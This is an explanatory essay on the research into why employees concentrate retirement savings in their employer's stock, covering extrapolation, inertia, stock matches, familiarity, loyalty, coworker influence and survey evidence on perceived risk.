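Many employees seem to judge what their employer's stock will return by how it has done so far. The best-known evidence comes from Shlomo Benartzi's *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), which compared 136 companies in the S&P 500. For the largest plan at each company, Benartzi measured how much of workers' discretionary contributions (those they can invest as they like) went into employer stock in 1993. These contributions reflect workers' choices better than account balances do, because balances also grow with the share price.

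Workers put 10.37% of these contributions into employer stock at the companies with the worst stock returns over the previous ten years, and 39.70% at the companies with the best.

This difference alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Buying more would make sense if stocks that had done well for ten years tended to keep doing well, or if workers at successful companies had private information. But Benartzi found that companies whose workers had put a lot into employer stock did not earn higher returns afterwards than companies whose workers had put in little. He therefore called the workers' extrapolation from past returns excessive.

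Stock returns vary so much that a test like this could miss a small advantage. Huberman and Sengmueller repeated it with more companies and several years of data. Their estimates imply that if workers at one company put 40% of their contributions into its stock and workers at another put in 10%, the two stocks returned practically the same over the next year, give or take about 3 percentage points. Dana's 60% holding needed nearly 6 extra points a year, so an advantage too small for this test to detect would not have justified it, though it might have justified a holding of 20%.

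We can't tell from contribution records whether workers bought their employer's stock because they expected its price to keep rising. Huberman and Sengmueller suggest that workers may instead become more willing to take risks after the stock has done well. Companies might also promote their stock more eagerly after a good year.

### Which past returns matter

Workers seem unlikely to check ten years of returns before choosing their investments. Huberman and Sengmueller followed 153 plans at S&P 500 companies during the 1990s, comparing each plan with itself over time. When a company's stock returned 22 percentage points more than usual in one year, the share of new contributions going into it rose by about 1.8 percentage points the next year. Returns from two years back had a slightly smaller effect, those from three years back had a much smaller one, and those from four years back had no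 detectable effect.

Huberman and Sengmueller explain Benartzi's ten-year pattern by inertia. Suppose a worker joins the plan in 1985, after a good year for the stock, puts 40% of her contributions into it and never changes that share. Her contributions in 1993 still reflect the stock's return in 1984. If a plan has many such workers, a single year's data will make old returns seem to influence current choices, even though nobody is still considering them. Once Huberman and Sengmueller accounted for each plan's allocation the year before, only the last two or three years of returns still mattered.

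Because of inertia, the average change also understates how strongly some workers react. If about 64% of participants leave their allocation alone in a given year, as the estimates suggest, the rest must have raised theirs by about 5 points on average to produce the overall increase of 1.8 points. This assumes that workers are no more likely to revisit their allocation after a good year than after a bad one.

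The size of the effect of past returns depends on which companies researchers study. Liang and Weisbenner (2002), in *Investor Behavior and the Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, used filings from 994 companies, most of them smaller than those Benartzi studied. They estimated that a doubling of the share price over a year raised the share of contributions going into employer stock by about 2 percentage points, while Benartzi's results implied 6. When they limited the sample to S&P 500 companies in 1993, their estimate rose to 5.2 points.

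Researchers disagree about whether gains or losses matter more. Huberman and Sengmueller found that workers bought more of their employer's stock after gains but did not cut back after losses. Liang and Weisbenner, looking at five-year periods, found that gains made no difference, but that after a 90% fall in the price, the share of contributions going into the stock was about 8 percentage points lower. They suspect the results differ because their sample includes more companies that had done badly.

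Volatility should matter a great deal to workers, since it largely determines what a concentrated holding costs them. Yet Huberman and Sengmueller found no detectable change in workers' contributions when their employer's stock became more volatile or its beta changed. Liang and Weisbenner, however, found that workers at companies with more volatile stock put less into it, and new participants in the study described next also bought less after a year of larger swings. Workers may notice volatility to some extent, but past returns have a more consistent effect on what they buy.

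### New contributions and existing balances

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Employees’ Investment Decisions about Company Stock*, used records for 94,191 participants in three large companies' plans between 1992 and 2000. Unlike company averages, these records can show who reacts to past returns and when. The researchers separated three decisions: how workers divided their first contribution, how they later changed that division, and how they moved money already in the account. They also split the employer's stock return over the previous year into the market's return and the amount by which the stock beat or trailed it.

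| Decision | After employer stock beat the market | After the whole market rose |
|---|---|---|
| First allocation | More into employer stock, less into other stocks | More into employer stock, less into other stocks |
| Later change to contributions | More likely to raise the share in employer stock | Less likely to raise it |
| Moving existing balances | No clear effect on employer stock; more likely to buy other stocks | Less likely to buy employer stock |

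New participants who joined after a good year for their employer's stock bought more of it and less of other stocks, so their total in stocks hardly changed but was less diversified. Among participants who later changed their contributions, the odds of increasing the share going to employer stock were about an eighth higher if that stock had beaten the market by 20 percentage points.

Choi and colleagues conclude that workers follow the trend when they invest new money but go against it when they move money already in their accounts, as if taking profits. The second part of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because workers who moved money were about as likely as usual to buy more employer stock when it had beaten the market. After a 20-point rise in the whole market, the odds that they would buy more were about a third lower, so workers who sell after a general rise aren't necessarily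 reacting to their own employer's success.

Huberman and Sengmueller even found that workers moved existing money into employer stock after it had done well. After a return 22 percentage points above normal, workers moved in about $1.10 for every $100 in the plan. This may be compatible with what Choi and colleagues found, because Huberman and Sengmueller separated the effect of a high return from the effect of already holding a lot of employer stock. For every 10 points by which the stock's share of the plan grew, workers moved out about $2.60 per $100 in the plan. The average share in their sample was 36%. If employer stock returns 22 points more than the other investments in such a plan, its share rises to about 41%, which should lead workers to move out about $1.20 per $100. That roughly cancels the $1.10 they move in. Choi and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so they could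 easily have found no overall effect.

In 1998, workers in Huberman and Sengmueller's full sample put $2.56 billion of new contributions into employer stock but moved a net $2.69 billion of existing money out of it. Some of the sellers were probably workers who had become old enough to sell matched shares under their plan's rules.

### The match as advice and as a default

Workers who wanted a set amount of employer stock would buy less of it themselves if their employer gave them some. Suppose Dana wants 20% of her account in employer stock, but a third of the money going into the account is a match in that stock. She should put none of her own contributions there and sell some of the matched shares when she can.

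Benartzi found that workers put more of their own contributions into employer stock when the company matched in stock. The share was 29% at companies that paid at least part of the match in their own stock, and 18% at companies that let workers invest the match as they chose. He thought workers took the match as advice, reasoning that the company knows its own stock and wouldn't hand it out if it were a bad investment. In one of his surveys, 45% of participants said they would put more of their own money into an international stock fund if their employer paid its match into that fund. Pride in the employer can't explain that answer, though people may not do what they say they would in a hypothetical plan.

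A match can also act as a default, an arrangement that continues unless the worker changes it, so a worker who ignores the match can still build up a large holding. If she takes the match as advice, she should buy more of the stock with her own contributions, but if it is only a default, those contributions should stay the same.

Comparisons between companies can't separate these effects from other differences. Vanguard, a large administrator of retirement plans, reported in 2025 that employer stock made up 6% of assets in plans where employers contributed cash and 19% where they contributed stock. The 19% includes the contributed shares. Suppose workers everywhere put 6% of their own contributions into employer stock, and employers add $1 for every $2. If the match is in stock, $1.12 of every $3 goes into employer stock, or 37%, even though workers make the same choices with their own money.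 Companies that contribute stock may also have workers who like the stock more, tighter rules on selling, or shares that have risen faster.

Liang and Weisbenner found that workers put 23% of their own contributions into employer stock when some of the employer's match had to be in it, and 15% when none did. But companies may choose a stock match because their workers already favor the stock. When Liang and Weisbenner compared each company before and after it changed its policy, adopting a stock match raised the share of workers' own contributions going into the stock by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the gap between companies therefore seems to come from other differences between them. The estimate is rough, because only 31 companies in the sample switched to a stock match and 33 switched away from one. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that workers offset changes in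 the match, because they had not adjusted their own contributions to compensate even five years after a switch.

Workers seem to treat other plan rules as guidance too. Some plans capped the share of contributions that could go into employer stock, often at 50%, a level few workers would have reached anyway. Workers in capped plans put about 7 percentage points less of their contributions into employer stock than other workers did, and the level of the cap made no clear difference. This evidence again comes mostly from comparing companies, but the gap is hard to explain if caps worked only by stopping people from buying more.

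The number of investment options also had a large effect. In plans with two options, workers put 59% of their contributions into employer stock. The share was 36% with three options, 26% with four, and 13% with ten or more. For plans with up to six options, the averages fit a rule in which workers divide their money equally among the options. A worker who follows this rule isn't expressing a view about her employer, since adding a bond fund to the plan would reduce her share in employer stock without changing the company's prospects.

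### The March 2003 experiment

*Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2007) analyzes what happened when a large American retailer changed its match in a way that came close to an experiment. The company contributed $1.50 for every dollar a worker put into the plan, up to 1% of pay, and 50 cents for every dollar over the next 4%. Until March 2003 it put the whole match into its own stock. Workers could sell those shares immediately, but few did.

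Starting in March 2003, the company required new participants to choose investments for the match as well as for their own contributions. Existing participants could now choose too, but if they did nothing, their match continued to go into employer stock. The change didn't make any new portfolios possible, because workers could already sell their matched shares and buy whatever they liked.

Choi and colleagues compared 1,015 workers who joined in February with 2,234 who joined in March. The two groups had similar incomes, averaging $27,000 to $29,000 a year, and had little reason to want very different amounts of employer stock. The table shows the average share of their 2003 contributions that went into employer stock.

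| Contributions going into employer stock | Joined in February | Joined in March |
|---|---|---|
| Own contributions | 23.2% | 19.9% |
| Match | 94.7% | 26.8% |
| Both together | 55.9% | 22.5% |

The February group put slightly more of their own money into employer stock than the March group did, instead of buying less to offset the match, and ended up with more than twice as much in total. Few of them later sold the extra stock. At the end of the year, employer stock made up 56.4% of their balances, compared with 22.4% for the March group.

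A worker earning $28,000 who contributed 5% of her pay would put in $1,400 a year and receive a match of $980. Under the old rules, if she put 23% of her own money into employer stock, she would buy $322 of it and receive the $980 match in stock as well. If she had wanted only the March group's share, about $540 of employer stock, she could have put her own $1,400 elsewhere and sold $440 of the matched shares.

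Choi and colleagues think most workers treated the match as a separate pot of money, a habit psychologists and economists call mental accounting. The February group put about 23% of their own contributions into employer stock, and the March group put in about 23% of their own contributions and the match combined. Both groups seem to have applied roughly the same proportion to whatever money they were asked to allocate.

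They considered whether some workers in the February group wanted to offset the match but couldn't do so without selling, since they couldn't contribute less than zero to employer stock. If so, workers in this group should have been much more likely to put none of their own money into the stock than workers who joined after the change were to put none of their total there. But the share was about half in both groups. Workers might also not have known about the match, but for that to explain the results, at least 92% would have had to be unaware of a benefit that the company often advertised.

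Employees may also have taken the old rule as advice to hold the company's stock, which the company withdrew in March. If they had lost a reason to trust the stock, existing participants should have started selling more after the change, but they did not. The advice effect was probably small. Workers who joined under the old rule put between 1.8 and 3.3 percentage points more of their own money into employer stock than those who joined under the new one, depending on how many months of enrollment Choi and colleagues compared. That is close to Liang and Weisbenner's 1.6 points, and inertia can't have hidden a larger reaction because these workers were filling in the form for the first time.

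The evidence comes from one company with fairly low-paid workers, and people with more at stake might pay closer attention. Within the company, though, better-paid workers ignored the match about as much as everyone else.

### Inertia

The retailer's older participants had 22 months after the change to redirect their match, and only 9% did. They were nearly as passive with their own contributions. In 2004, 86% of participants had the same share going into employer stock as in 2003. Among those who had joined in late 1998 and were still there five years later, 72% had never moved from their original choice or had come back to it.

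Workers at the three companies in the 2004 study were more active. Three years after joining, 58% had changed their contributions or moved existing money at least once, and after six years 80% had. Those companies had adopted internet trading early, which probably made changes easier. By contrast, Huberman and Sengmueller cite a study of TIAA-CREF, a retirement fund used mainly by university staff, in which more than half of participants went nine years without changing how they divided their contributions.

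Adding investment options to a plan can take years to have its full effect on contributions to employer stock. If workers divided their money equally among the options, employer stock's share of contributions would fall from 20% to 10% when a plan went from five options to ten. Liang and Weisbenner's estimates imply a fall of about 2 points in the first year and nearly 9 after five years. New workers replacing departing ones could account for part of this gradual decline, but Liang and Weisbenner judged normal staff turnover too slow to account for all of it.

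In 2005 the retailer changed the default for participants who had joined before March 2003 and had never chosen investments for their match. It began investing their new matching contributions the same way as their own contributions, but left the employer shares they already held in place. Most of them again did nothing, and the portion of their match going into employer stock fell sharply. For years their accounts had looked like those of people with great confidence in the company, but few asked it to keep buying its stock for them once it stopped.

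## Comparisons between workers that test familiarity, loyalty and coworker influence

Inertia and stock matches don't account for all the employer stock that workers hold. At the retailer that changed its match, new participants who had to choose every investment themselves still put more than a fifth of their contributions into employer stock. They could have had at least three reasons for wanting it.

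Suppose three of Dana's colleagues each put 20% of their contributions into the pump maker's stock. One is confused by a fund of 500 companies and feels safer with a business whose factory she walks through every day. Another understands funds well but wants to back the company that gave him his first job. The third works in sales and sees orders rising before shareholders do. Their account records are identical, although the first acted on familiarity, the second on loyalty and the third on private information. All three might also tell an interviewer that they believe in the company.

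To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare people who differ in one respect, such as familiarity or loyalty, but not the others. They can test familiarity well by studying outsiders who know a company well but have no access to its private information. They can test loyalty by comparing people who know a company equally well but feel differently about it. If employees invest based on private information, their choices should predict returns, and some employees should avoid the stock because some of what they learn is bad news.

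### Customers who bought the local telephone company

Huberman (2001) studied outsiders of this kind in *Familiarity Breeds Investment*. The 1984 breakup of AT&T created seven regional telephone companies, each the main provider of local service in its territory. All seven were large and traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so someone in Atlanta could buy shares in the California company as easily as in the local one.

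Each company told Huberman how many shareholders it had in each state in late 1996. The data covered 47 states and Washington, D.C. Everywhere except Montana, more people held shares in the local company than in any of the other six. In most states, the average investor also held more money in it. Typical accounts held between $10,000 and $20,000, a lot for an ordinary household to put into one stock. The companies' own employees do not explain the result, because the shares in a 401(k) plan appeared in the data as a single account belonging to the plan's trustee.

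Telephone customers probably knew nothing useful about these stocks. A customer finds out how quickly the company repairs a line, but learns little from that about next year's profits that professional analysts don't already know. Some of the seven stocks were also bound to do worse than others, and well-informed customers in the regions those companies served should have favored another region's company. But people preferred the local one almost everywhere.

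The local stock also did not protect households against other risks. Its price might rise if telephone charges went up, and so offset a higher phone bill, but Huberman points out that the bill is too small to justify a large holding. A household's jobs and income depend on the regional economy, as do the local telephone company's profits, so by this reasoning people should have owned less of the local company than of the other six.

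Huberman's idea of familiarity is broad, though. He writes that people feel comfortable with a business they can see, but also that they root for the home team, which is closer to loyalty. He also mentions 21 mutual funds that held only Texas municipal bonds. Investors usually buy their own state's bonds to avoid state income tax, but Texas has none, and he calls buying such a fund an act of Texan patriotism. State totals can't show whether shareholders bought stock in a telephone company because they knew it or because they were fond of it.

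Keloharju, Knüpfer and Linnainmaa (2011), in *From Customers to Shareholders*, combined Finnish records of every investor's holdings and trades with records of which stockbroker each investor used. Eight of the brokers were listed on the stock exchange at some point between 1995 and 2002. Among people who owned stock in at least one of these eight, a broker's customers were 74% more likely than non-customers to own its shares, after allowing for differences between investors and between brokers. The effect was just as strong among people who lived far from any of the brokers' headquarters, so a preference for local companies doesn't explain it.

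Customers were also slower to sell their broker's shares. Merely having heard of the company can't explain this, since all investors have heard of the stocks they own. Customers earned no better returns on the shares than other investors, and the prices at which they offered to trade suggest that they valued the stock about the same. They also avoided the shares of their broker's direct competitors. Someone who only prefers well-known names has no reason to do that, but a loyal customer might feel uncomfortable investing in a rival. Keloharju and colleagues conclude that customers' preferences mattered more than their beliefs about the stock.

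Employees' loyalty could plausibly be stronger, since most people depend far more on their employer than on their broker, but the Finnish records don't test that. Owning stock can also make people loyal. Columbia Business School's *Owning Company's Stock Drives Brand Loyalty and Increases Spending* describes a program that gave people $5 or $10 of stock in companies such as Taco Bell and ExxonMobil. Their weekly spending at those companies doubled. If loyal employees own more employer stock, some of them may have become loyal after they got it.

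### Employees of stand-alone firms and conglomerates

The best-known test of loyalty among employees avoids this problem by comparing companies with different structures. *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (Cohen, 2009) relies on the fact that a 401(k) plan offers stock in the whole company, not in individual divisions. An employee of a firm that makes only pumps can invest directly in the business she works in, but an engineer in the pump division of a conglomerate has to buy stock in the entire group, which may include an insurer and a chain of hotels. If employees buy stock out of loyalty to their own business, company stock should appeal less to conglomerate employees than to employees of single-business firms.

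Employees of stand-alone firms invested 10 percentage points (75%) more in company stock than employees of conglomerates, which implies averages of about 23% and 13%.

Employees of conglomerates buy less company stock than employees of single-business firms, although portfolio theory implies that they should buy more. Suppose Dana's employer, a pump maker whose stock has a volatility of 40%, merged with three unrelated businesses of the same size and riskiness. Much of the company-specific risk would cancel out, and the combined stock's volatility would be about 24%. By the earlier calculation, someone who owned nothing else and had to hold the combined stock for ten years would value a dollar of it at 79 cents, compared with 51 cents for a dollar of the pump maker's stock. Dana's pay and her shares would also depend less on the same events.

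Cohen estimated that loyalty costs employees nearly 20% of their retirement income. A cost that large accumulates only over a long holding period. With the pump maker's volatility and the method used for Dana, holding 23% in employer stock instead of 13% costs about 4% of the account's value over ten years and about 15% over forty.

The gap between the two kinds of company could have other causes, such as firm size. Conglomerates tend to be large, and *Inside Information and the Own Company Stock Puzzle* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2005) reports that an earlier draft of Cohen's paper found that employees of small firms also hold more company stock. Loyalty might explain this too, since it may come more easily in a small firm, but the effects of size and structure still have to be separated.

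Plan design could matter as much. Liang and Weisbenner's averages for plans with three and four investment options differ by 10 percentage points, so one extra option in the average conglomerate's plan could produce the whole gap. Matching contributions in employer stock might also be more common at one kind of company.

Comparisons within firms help here because people who work for the same company usually share its size, investment menu and employer match. Cohen also compared groups of employees who differed in loyalty, across and within firms, and again found support for the loyalty explanation. The earlier draft reported that employees who moved from stand-alone firms to conglomerates cut their holdings of employer stock. This is hard to explain by saying that conglomerates attract more cautious people, but workers who change employers generally also get a new menu and match.

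An employee's work affects the share price more at a stand-alone firm than at a conglomerate, but the difference is too small to explain why employees would buy more stock there. If an employee's extra effort adds $100,000 to the value of a $1 billion company in which she owns $20,000 of stock, her shares gain $2. At a conglomerate four times as large, they would gain 50 cents. Employees may well like owning a company in which they can see their own work, though.

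Familiarity is harder to rule out. Dana knows nearly everything her company does, while the conglomerate's engineer knows pumps and perhaps nothing about hotels. Someone who just prefers to invest in what she knows would also buy more of her employer's stock if she worked at the stand-alone firm. The 10-point gap is evidence that attachment or familiarity matters, but comparing company structures doesn't show how much each contributes.

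### Could information explain the same gap?

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp argue that a rational employee could behave just as those in Cohen's study did, without any loyalty. In their model, she has a limited capacity to learn, which she can use to study either the stock market or her own future pay. Her pay is usually the bigger risk, and knowing more about it helps her decide how hard to work. But her pay depends partly on the same events as her employer's stock, so learning about her pay also teaches her about the stock. The stock becomes less uncertain for her than for outsiders, and she can sensibly hold more of it. In their numerical example, learning raises her average holding of employer stock from 28% to 57%.

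An employee's pay at a conglomerate is less informative about the whole group's stock. When Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp halve the link between pay and stock in their model, the employee does better to study the market instead, and her holding of the stock drops to what it would be if she had learned nothing. The model thus produces the gap Cohen found from information alone.

The model shows that this could happen, but it provides no evidence that employees know enough. It also implies that an informed employee's holding should rise and fall with what she learns, which fits badly with account records. Most of the retailer's participants did not change their contributions from one year to the next, and Benartzi found no sign that heavy buyers had useful information. Employees who trade more actively might still be well informed.

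### What colleagues learn from each other

NAPA, a trade association for retirement plan advisers, describes research by the economist Favreau, who concluded that employees follow their coworkers' or managers' investment preferences more than any calculation of risk. He had expected people with shares in an employee stock ownership plan to buy less employer stock in their 401(k), but they bought more. NAPA's own explanation is that companies with a strong ownership culture promote their stock everywhere. Coworker influence is therefore hard to isolate in any study, since people in the same company may act alike without influencing each other, because they hear the same speeches and watch the same share price.

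Ouimet and Tate (2017), in *Learning from Coworkers*, tested coworker influence by comparing employees of the same firm in different cities. They used records from the stock purchase plans of more than 500 listed US companies between 2004 and 2013. All employees of a firm could buy the same shares at the same discount in the same months, so news about the company can't explain why more people joined the plan in one office than in another. Ouimet and Tate also compared each office with other firms' offices in the same metropolitan area to remove the effect of local economic conditions. They measured participation in a random half of each office and tested its effect on the other half, so that no employee's own choice was counted among their coworkers' choices.

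When participation in a stock purchase plan was 10 percentage points higher in an office, an employee there was 1.5 points more likely to join. But this might happen without coworker influence if, for example, a company keeps its accountants in one city and its factory workers in another, and accountants join more often whatever their colleagues do. Ouimet and Tate therefore also ran a test based on age. Workers in their thirties join purchase plans more often than workers in their late fifties. If a 45-year-old is more likely to join in an office full of people in their thirties than in an older office of the same firm, her colleagues have probably influenced her. This test gave an effect of about 2.5 points. It relies on the assumption that an office's age mix affects her decision only through her colleagues' choices.

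These effects are modest. If a seminar persuaded an extra 10% of an office to join, and each person then responded to the others at the estimated rates, participation would rise by 12 or 13 points in total. Coworker influence would account for 2 or 3 of those points.

Colleagues also influenced how soon people sold. More than a fifth of participants sold shares within two weeks of buying them, which locks in the discount. In offices where these quick sales were 10 percentage points more common, an employee was 0.7 points more likely to make one, or 2.5 points in a test that used the office's mix of age, sex and income. Colleagues seem to have given each other advice on how to use the plan, which for many meant selling the stock quickly.

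Other results fit this interpretation. Participation choices were confidential, so there was little social pressure to join. Employees under 40, who have less financial experience, responded most to their colleagues. Ouimet and Tate also found that employees influenced each other much less in offices without staff likely to understand the plan, such as accountants, engineers and human resources workers.

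An important limitation of the design is that the researchers compared offices within a firm, which removed anything that affected the whole firm at once. If a chief executive's speeches or a rising share price made employees everywhere more enthusiastic, and they then encouraged each other across offices, the estimates would not include that effect. The results also don't show that coworkers persuade each other to hold stock for years. Ouimet and Tate acknowledge that the same networks could spread bad habits, but in purchase plans they could observe mainly a good one.

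### Which explanations remain

| Comparison | Explanation it supports | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers in different regions | Familiarity | Loyalty to the region or the company |
| Customers and non-customers of Finnish brokers | Loyalty | Little among customers, but employees may differ |
| Stand-alone firms and conglomerates | Loyalty | Familiarity, information or differences between plans |
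| Offices of the same firm | Advice from coworkers | Other differences between offices |

The case against private information is strongest for customers, who had little chance of obtaining any and, in Finland, earned no extra returns. Employees can obtain private information, and only the returns on their trades can show whether they use it. To separate loyalty from familiarity among employees, researchers would also need to ask them how attached they feel to the company and how well they know it, then compare the answers with their stockholdings.

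## What employees say about their employer's risk and prospects

An employee who thinks well of her employer's stock might consider it safer than a diversified fund, expect it to earn more than the fund, or believe that its price has little to do with whether she keeps her job. Surveys have covered perceived risk fairly well. On returns, they have mostly recorded whether employees expect the price to rise, not by how much. Researchers have rarely asked employees how closely their job security follows the stock price.

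### Is employer stock safer than a fund?

Whether an employer's stock is safer than a diversified stock fund is a good survey question because it has a right answer. A single stock's price swings far more than a broad index does, so an employee who calls her employer's stock safer is almost certainly wrong.

Mitchell and Utkus describe a Vanguard survey, published in 2002, in which U.S. retirement plan participants rated the risk of several investments from 1 to 10. On average, they rated employer stock as less risky than a stock fund but "individual stocks" as riskier. They seemed to understand that a single stock is risky but to make an exception for their own employer's. Their average ratings for money market funds, bond funds, stock funds, employer stock and individual stocks all fell between 4.2 and 6.3, a surprisingly narrow range.

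The insurer John Hancock reported similar results in 2001, the year Enron collapsed. The publication date suggests that Vanguard's participants answered after the collapse. If so, they were still making the mistake despite the news.

Benartzi, Thaler, Utkus and Sunstein (2007) asked 401(k) participants whether company stock was riskier than a diversified fund, less risky or about the same, and a substantial proportion said it was less risky. Pendleton and Robinson (2018), in *Lack of diversification among employee stock owners*, asked the same question of 943 British employees who owned shares in their employer, and 31% said the shares were less risky. Some of the other 69% wrongly thought the two were equally risky. Higher earners, who probably had more education and financial experience, did only slightly better. The correlation between income and making the mistake was -0.10, so income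 accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers.

Vanguard still wrote in June 2026 that most participants consider company stock safer than a diversified equity fund. If that claim comes from the 2002 survey, the published averages are not enough to support it. Employer stock could have a lower average risk rating than a fund if 40% of participants rated it much safer and the other 60% rated it slightly riskier. Among the British share owners, who might be expected to think especially well of their company, under a third considered its stock safer.

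Employees may know their company well, but they would have to know a great deal for its stock to be as predictable to them as the fund is to everyone else. John Maynard Keynes, whom Pendleton and Robinson quote, thought investors should put fairly large sums into businesses they understand, since spreading money over unfamiliar ones adds risk. But if an employer's stock is twice as volatile as the fund, an employee would need to foresee three-quarters of the variance in its returns to make it as predictable. With the 40% and 16% volatilities used earlier for the pump maker and the market, she would need to foresee 84%, and someone who could do that would also know when to sell.

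### Expected returns and the link with the job

Contribution records don't show whether workers who buy employer stock after it has risen expect it to keep rising. According to Pendleton and Robinson, Benartzi's 2001 study of extrapolation included survey evidence of a high correlation between a stock's past returns and the returns individuals predicted for it. This makes it more likely that the buyers do expect further gains.

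About a third of the British share owners thought the price had risen over the past year and expected it to rise again in the next. This is weak evidence of excessive optimism, since investors buy shares expecting a positive return. An employee who expected a rise of 8% would give the same answer as one who expected 40%.

Other survey questions mix risk and return. Pendleton and Robinson cite a survey by Kimball and Shumway in which nearly 20% of respondents thought employees should hold most of their retirement money in their own company's stock. This is bad advice, but respondents may have given it because they underrated the risk, overrated the return or thought employees ought to support their company.

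Mitchell and Utkus suggest that workers may feel comfortable with employer stock if they believe its returns are unrelated to their pay, but they offer no survey evidence that workers believe this. A survey could ask employees how likely they would be to lose their job in a year when the company's shares fell by half, and researchers could compare the answers with layoffs at companies whose shares had fallen that far. An employee who knows that the stock is volatile could still underestimate her risk of losing her job when it falls, and she would then overestimate how well her savings would support her if she were laid off.

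### Attitudes and holdings in the same people

Pendleton and Robinson could test loyalty and familiarity separately, because they asked the same employees how attached they felt to the company, how well they thought they knew it and how much of their savings was in its stock.

Their respondents belonged to Save As You Earn, a British scheme in which employees save a fixed sum each month, up to £250 at the time, and receive options to buy company shares after three or five years. The option price is typically 20% below the market price at the start. When the savings period ends, employees can take the cash or buy the shares, which they can then sell or keep. After their most recent savings period, a third of participants had taken the cash, and 43% of those who bought shares had sold them immediately or soon afterward.

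Of the employees who kept shares, 22% held at least half of their savings and investments, excluding their home and company pension, in employer stock. Most of them had small savings, and the scheme seems to have been the main way many of them saved. Employees with at least three-quarters of their savings in the stock held about £18,000 of it on average, and little else. Those with under 5% in the stock held about £4,000 of it, which implies savings of at least £80,000.

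Pendleton and Robinson then estimated how each attitude or habit was related to concentration, controlling for the others and for age, sex, pay and employer. The table adds together their estimates for the two most concentrated groups, which held 50 to 74% and 75 to 100% of their savings in employer stock.

| Difference between two otherwise similar employees | Change in the chance of holding at least half of savings in employer stock |
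|---|---|
| Never reviews personal finances, instead of quarterly | +11.1 points |
| Reviews them less than once a year, instead of quarterly | +8.4 points |
| Thinks the stock is safer than a diversified fund | +4.3 points |
| One point higher on a five-point scale of reciprocity | +3.3 points |
| One point higher on "I feel I know this company really well" | +2.9 points |
| Saw the price rise and expects another rise | -1.6 points (not statistically significant) |
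| One point higher on a five-point scale of commitment | No change |

Inertia has the largest estimate. For employees who never review their finances, it is half as large as the overall 22%. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since people who reviewed their finances twice a year were slightly more concentrated than those who did so once. Causation could also run the other way, as Pendleton and Robinson acknowledge, because people happy with a large holding may see no reason to review it.

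Commitment made no difference in Pendleton and Robinson's study, which is some evidence against the loyalty explanation. The scale measured whether employees were proud to say where they worked, felt part of the company and liked to make an effort for it. Commitment and familiarity tended to go together, so familiarity might have masked some of commitment's effect. But commitment still made no difference when Pendleton and Robinson left out the measures most closely related to it. Benartzi had also found no significant relationship between commitment and holdings. The higher holdings that Cohen found at single-business firms may therefore reflect familiarity more than loyalty.

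Loyalty may still matter, for two reasons. The analysis covered only people who had joined the scheme, bought shares and kept some, so it would miss any effect of loyalty on whether employees take those steps. Also, reciprocity, which did predict concentration, is close to what many people mean by loyalty. The reciprocity score measured whether being in the scheme made employees want to give something back to the company or feel obliged to help its managers. It averaged only 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for commitment, so employees tended to be proud of their company without feeling that they owed it much for the shares. Employees who had made a lot of money from the scheme might also feel more grateful as a result.

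Commitment seems to affect what employees say they want. A French study by Caramelli and Carberry, cited by Pendleton and Robinson, found that more committed employees had a stronger preference for investing in employer stock, as did employees who thought its past returns had been good. The British study found neither relationship in actual holdings, although owners who thought the price had risen by more than 10% in the past year held a larger share of their savings in the stock. A rise that large increases the stock's share of savings even if the owner does nothing. Some workers may also buy after a rise while others sell, so total holdings would change little.

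All these relationships are modest. Adding 15 variables for where people worked improved the statistical fit more than twice as much as adding all the attitudes, review habits and perceptions of the share price. The survey didn't establish why, but companies differ in how long they have run the scheme, how well their shares have done and how they promote ownership. The response rate was only about 3%, because the invitation was a short notice in a paper statement and employees had to type in a web address. People who never look at their finances were probably the least likely to respond.

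### Beliefs inferred from 401(k) choices

Researchers can also infer workers' expectations from the investments those workers choose. But a worker with little money in stocks might expect low returns or might just dislike risk. *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?* (Egan, MacKay and Yang, 2021) uses differences in fund fees to distinguish between these explanations.

They assume that investors weigh expected return against risk. With one stock fund and one safe investment, a standard version of this choice is

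share in stocks = (expected return − fee) / (risk aversion × variance)

where the expected return is measured above the safe rate. Suppose workers in a plan put 60% of their money into a stock fund that charges nothing and has a volatility of 16%. If a fee of half a percentage point would cut their share to 55%, then each point of return is worth 10 points of the portfolio to them, which corresponds to a risk aversion of about 3.9. To have chosen 60% in the first place, they must have expected the fund to return 6 points more than the safe rate. Workers in another plan who respond to fees in the same way but hold only 40% must expect 4 points.

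The full model covers many funds at once. A fund company might charge more for a fund that investors are already excited about, so Egan and colleagues use only the part of a fund's fee that they can predict from what the company charges for other types of funds. Their data cover about 70,000 plans from 2009 to 2019 but contain only each plan's total holdings, so the method estimates the average belief in a workplace, not any individual's.

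The average worker behaved as if she expected the stock market to return 9.6 percentage points a year more than safe investments. The S&P 500 actually returned 10.7 points more over those years, so workers as a group were not too optimistic about the market. In a later version of the paper, Egan and colleagues find that differences in expectations explain twice as much of the variation in portfolios as differences in risk aversion.

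Some of these differences are related to people's work. Workers in real estate expected the stock market to return 2.3 percentage points a year more than workers in construction did, although the two industries seem exposed to similar risks. Workers at listed companies expected higher market returns when their own employer's stock, investment, workforce and sales had grown strongly, even compared with workers at other companies in the same industry and year. One company's results are very weak evidence about the whole market, so these workers seem to have generalized from what they saw at work.

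The study measures workers' beliefs about the market, not about their employer's own stock. But workers who become more hopeful about hundreds of other companies when their employer does well would probably become more hopeful about their employer too.

Inertia could also bias this method, because the method treats holdings as choices. A worker who stays in a default fund to avoid the trouble of switching may look pessimistic. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, Choukhmane and de Silva compared how workers responded to different default funds. They concluded that 94% would want to own some stocks if nothing got in the way of choosing, which is very different from what workers actually held. In their model, an adjustment cost equivalent to $160 helps explain the gap. Egan and colleagues checked for inertia by looking only at new plans in their first year, excluding the default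 options, and got similar average estimates. They also found that workers extrapolated from the past returns of funds newly added to the menu, which old allocations can't explain.

Optimism is also hard to infer from holdings because portfolios vary only weakly with expectations. In the example above, one more percentage point of expected return raises the share in stocks by 10 points. In survey research on Vanguard investors that Egan and colleagues cite, investors who expected one more point of return held only 1.3 to 3.6 points more in stocks, even in tax-favored accounts. Many people hold much the same portfolio as colleagues who are considerably more optimistic.

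### Does optimism mean bias?

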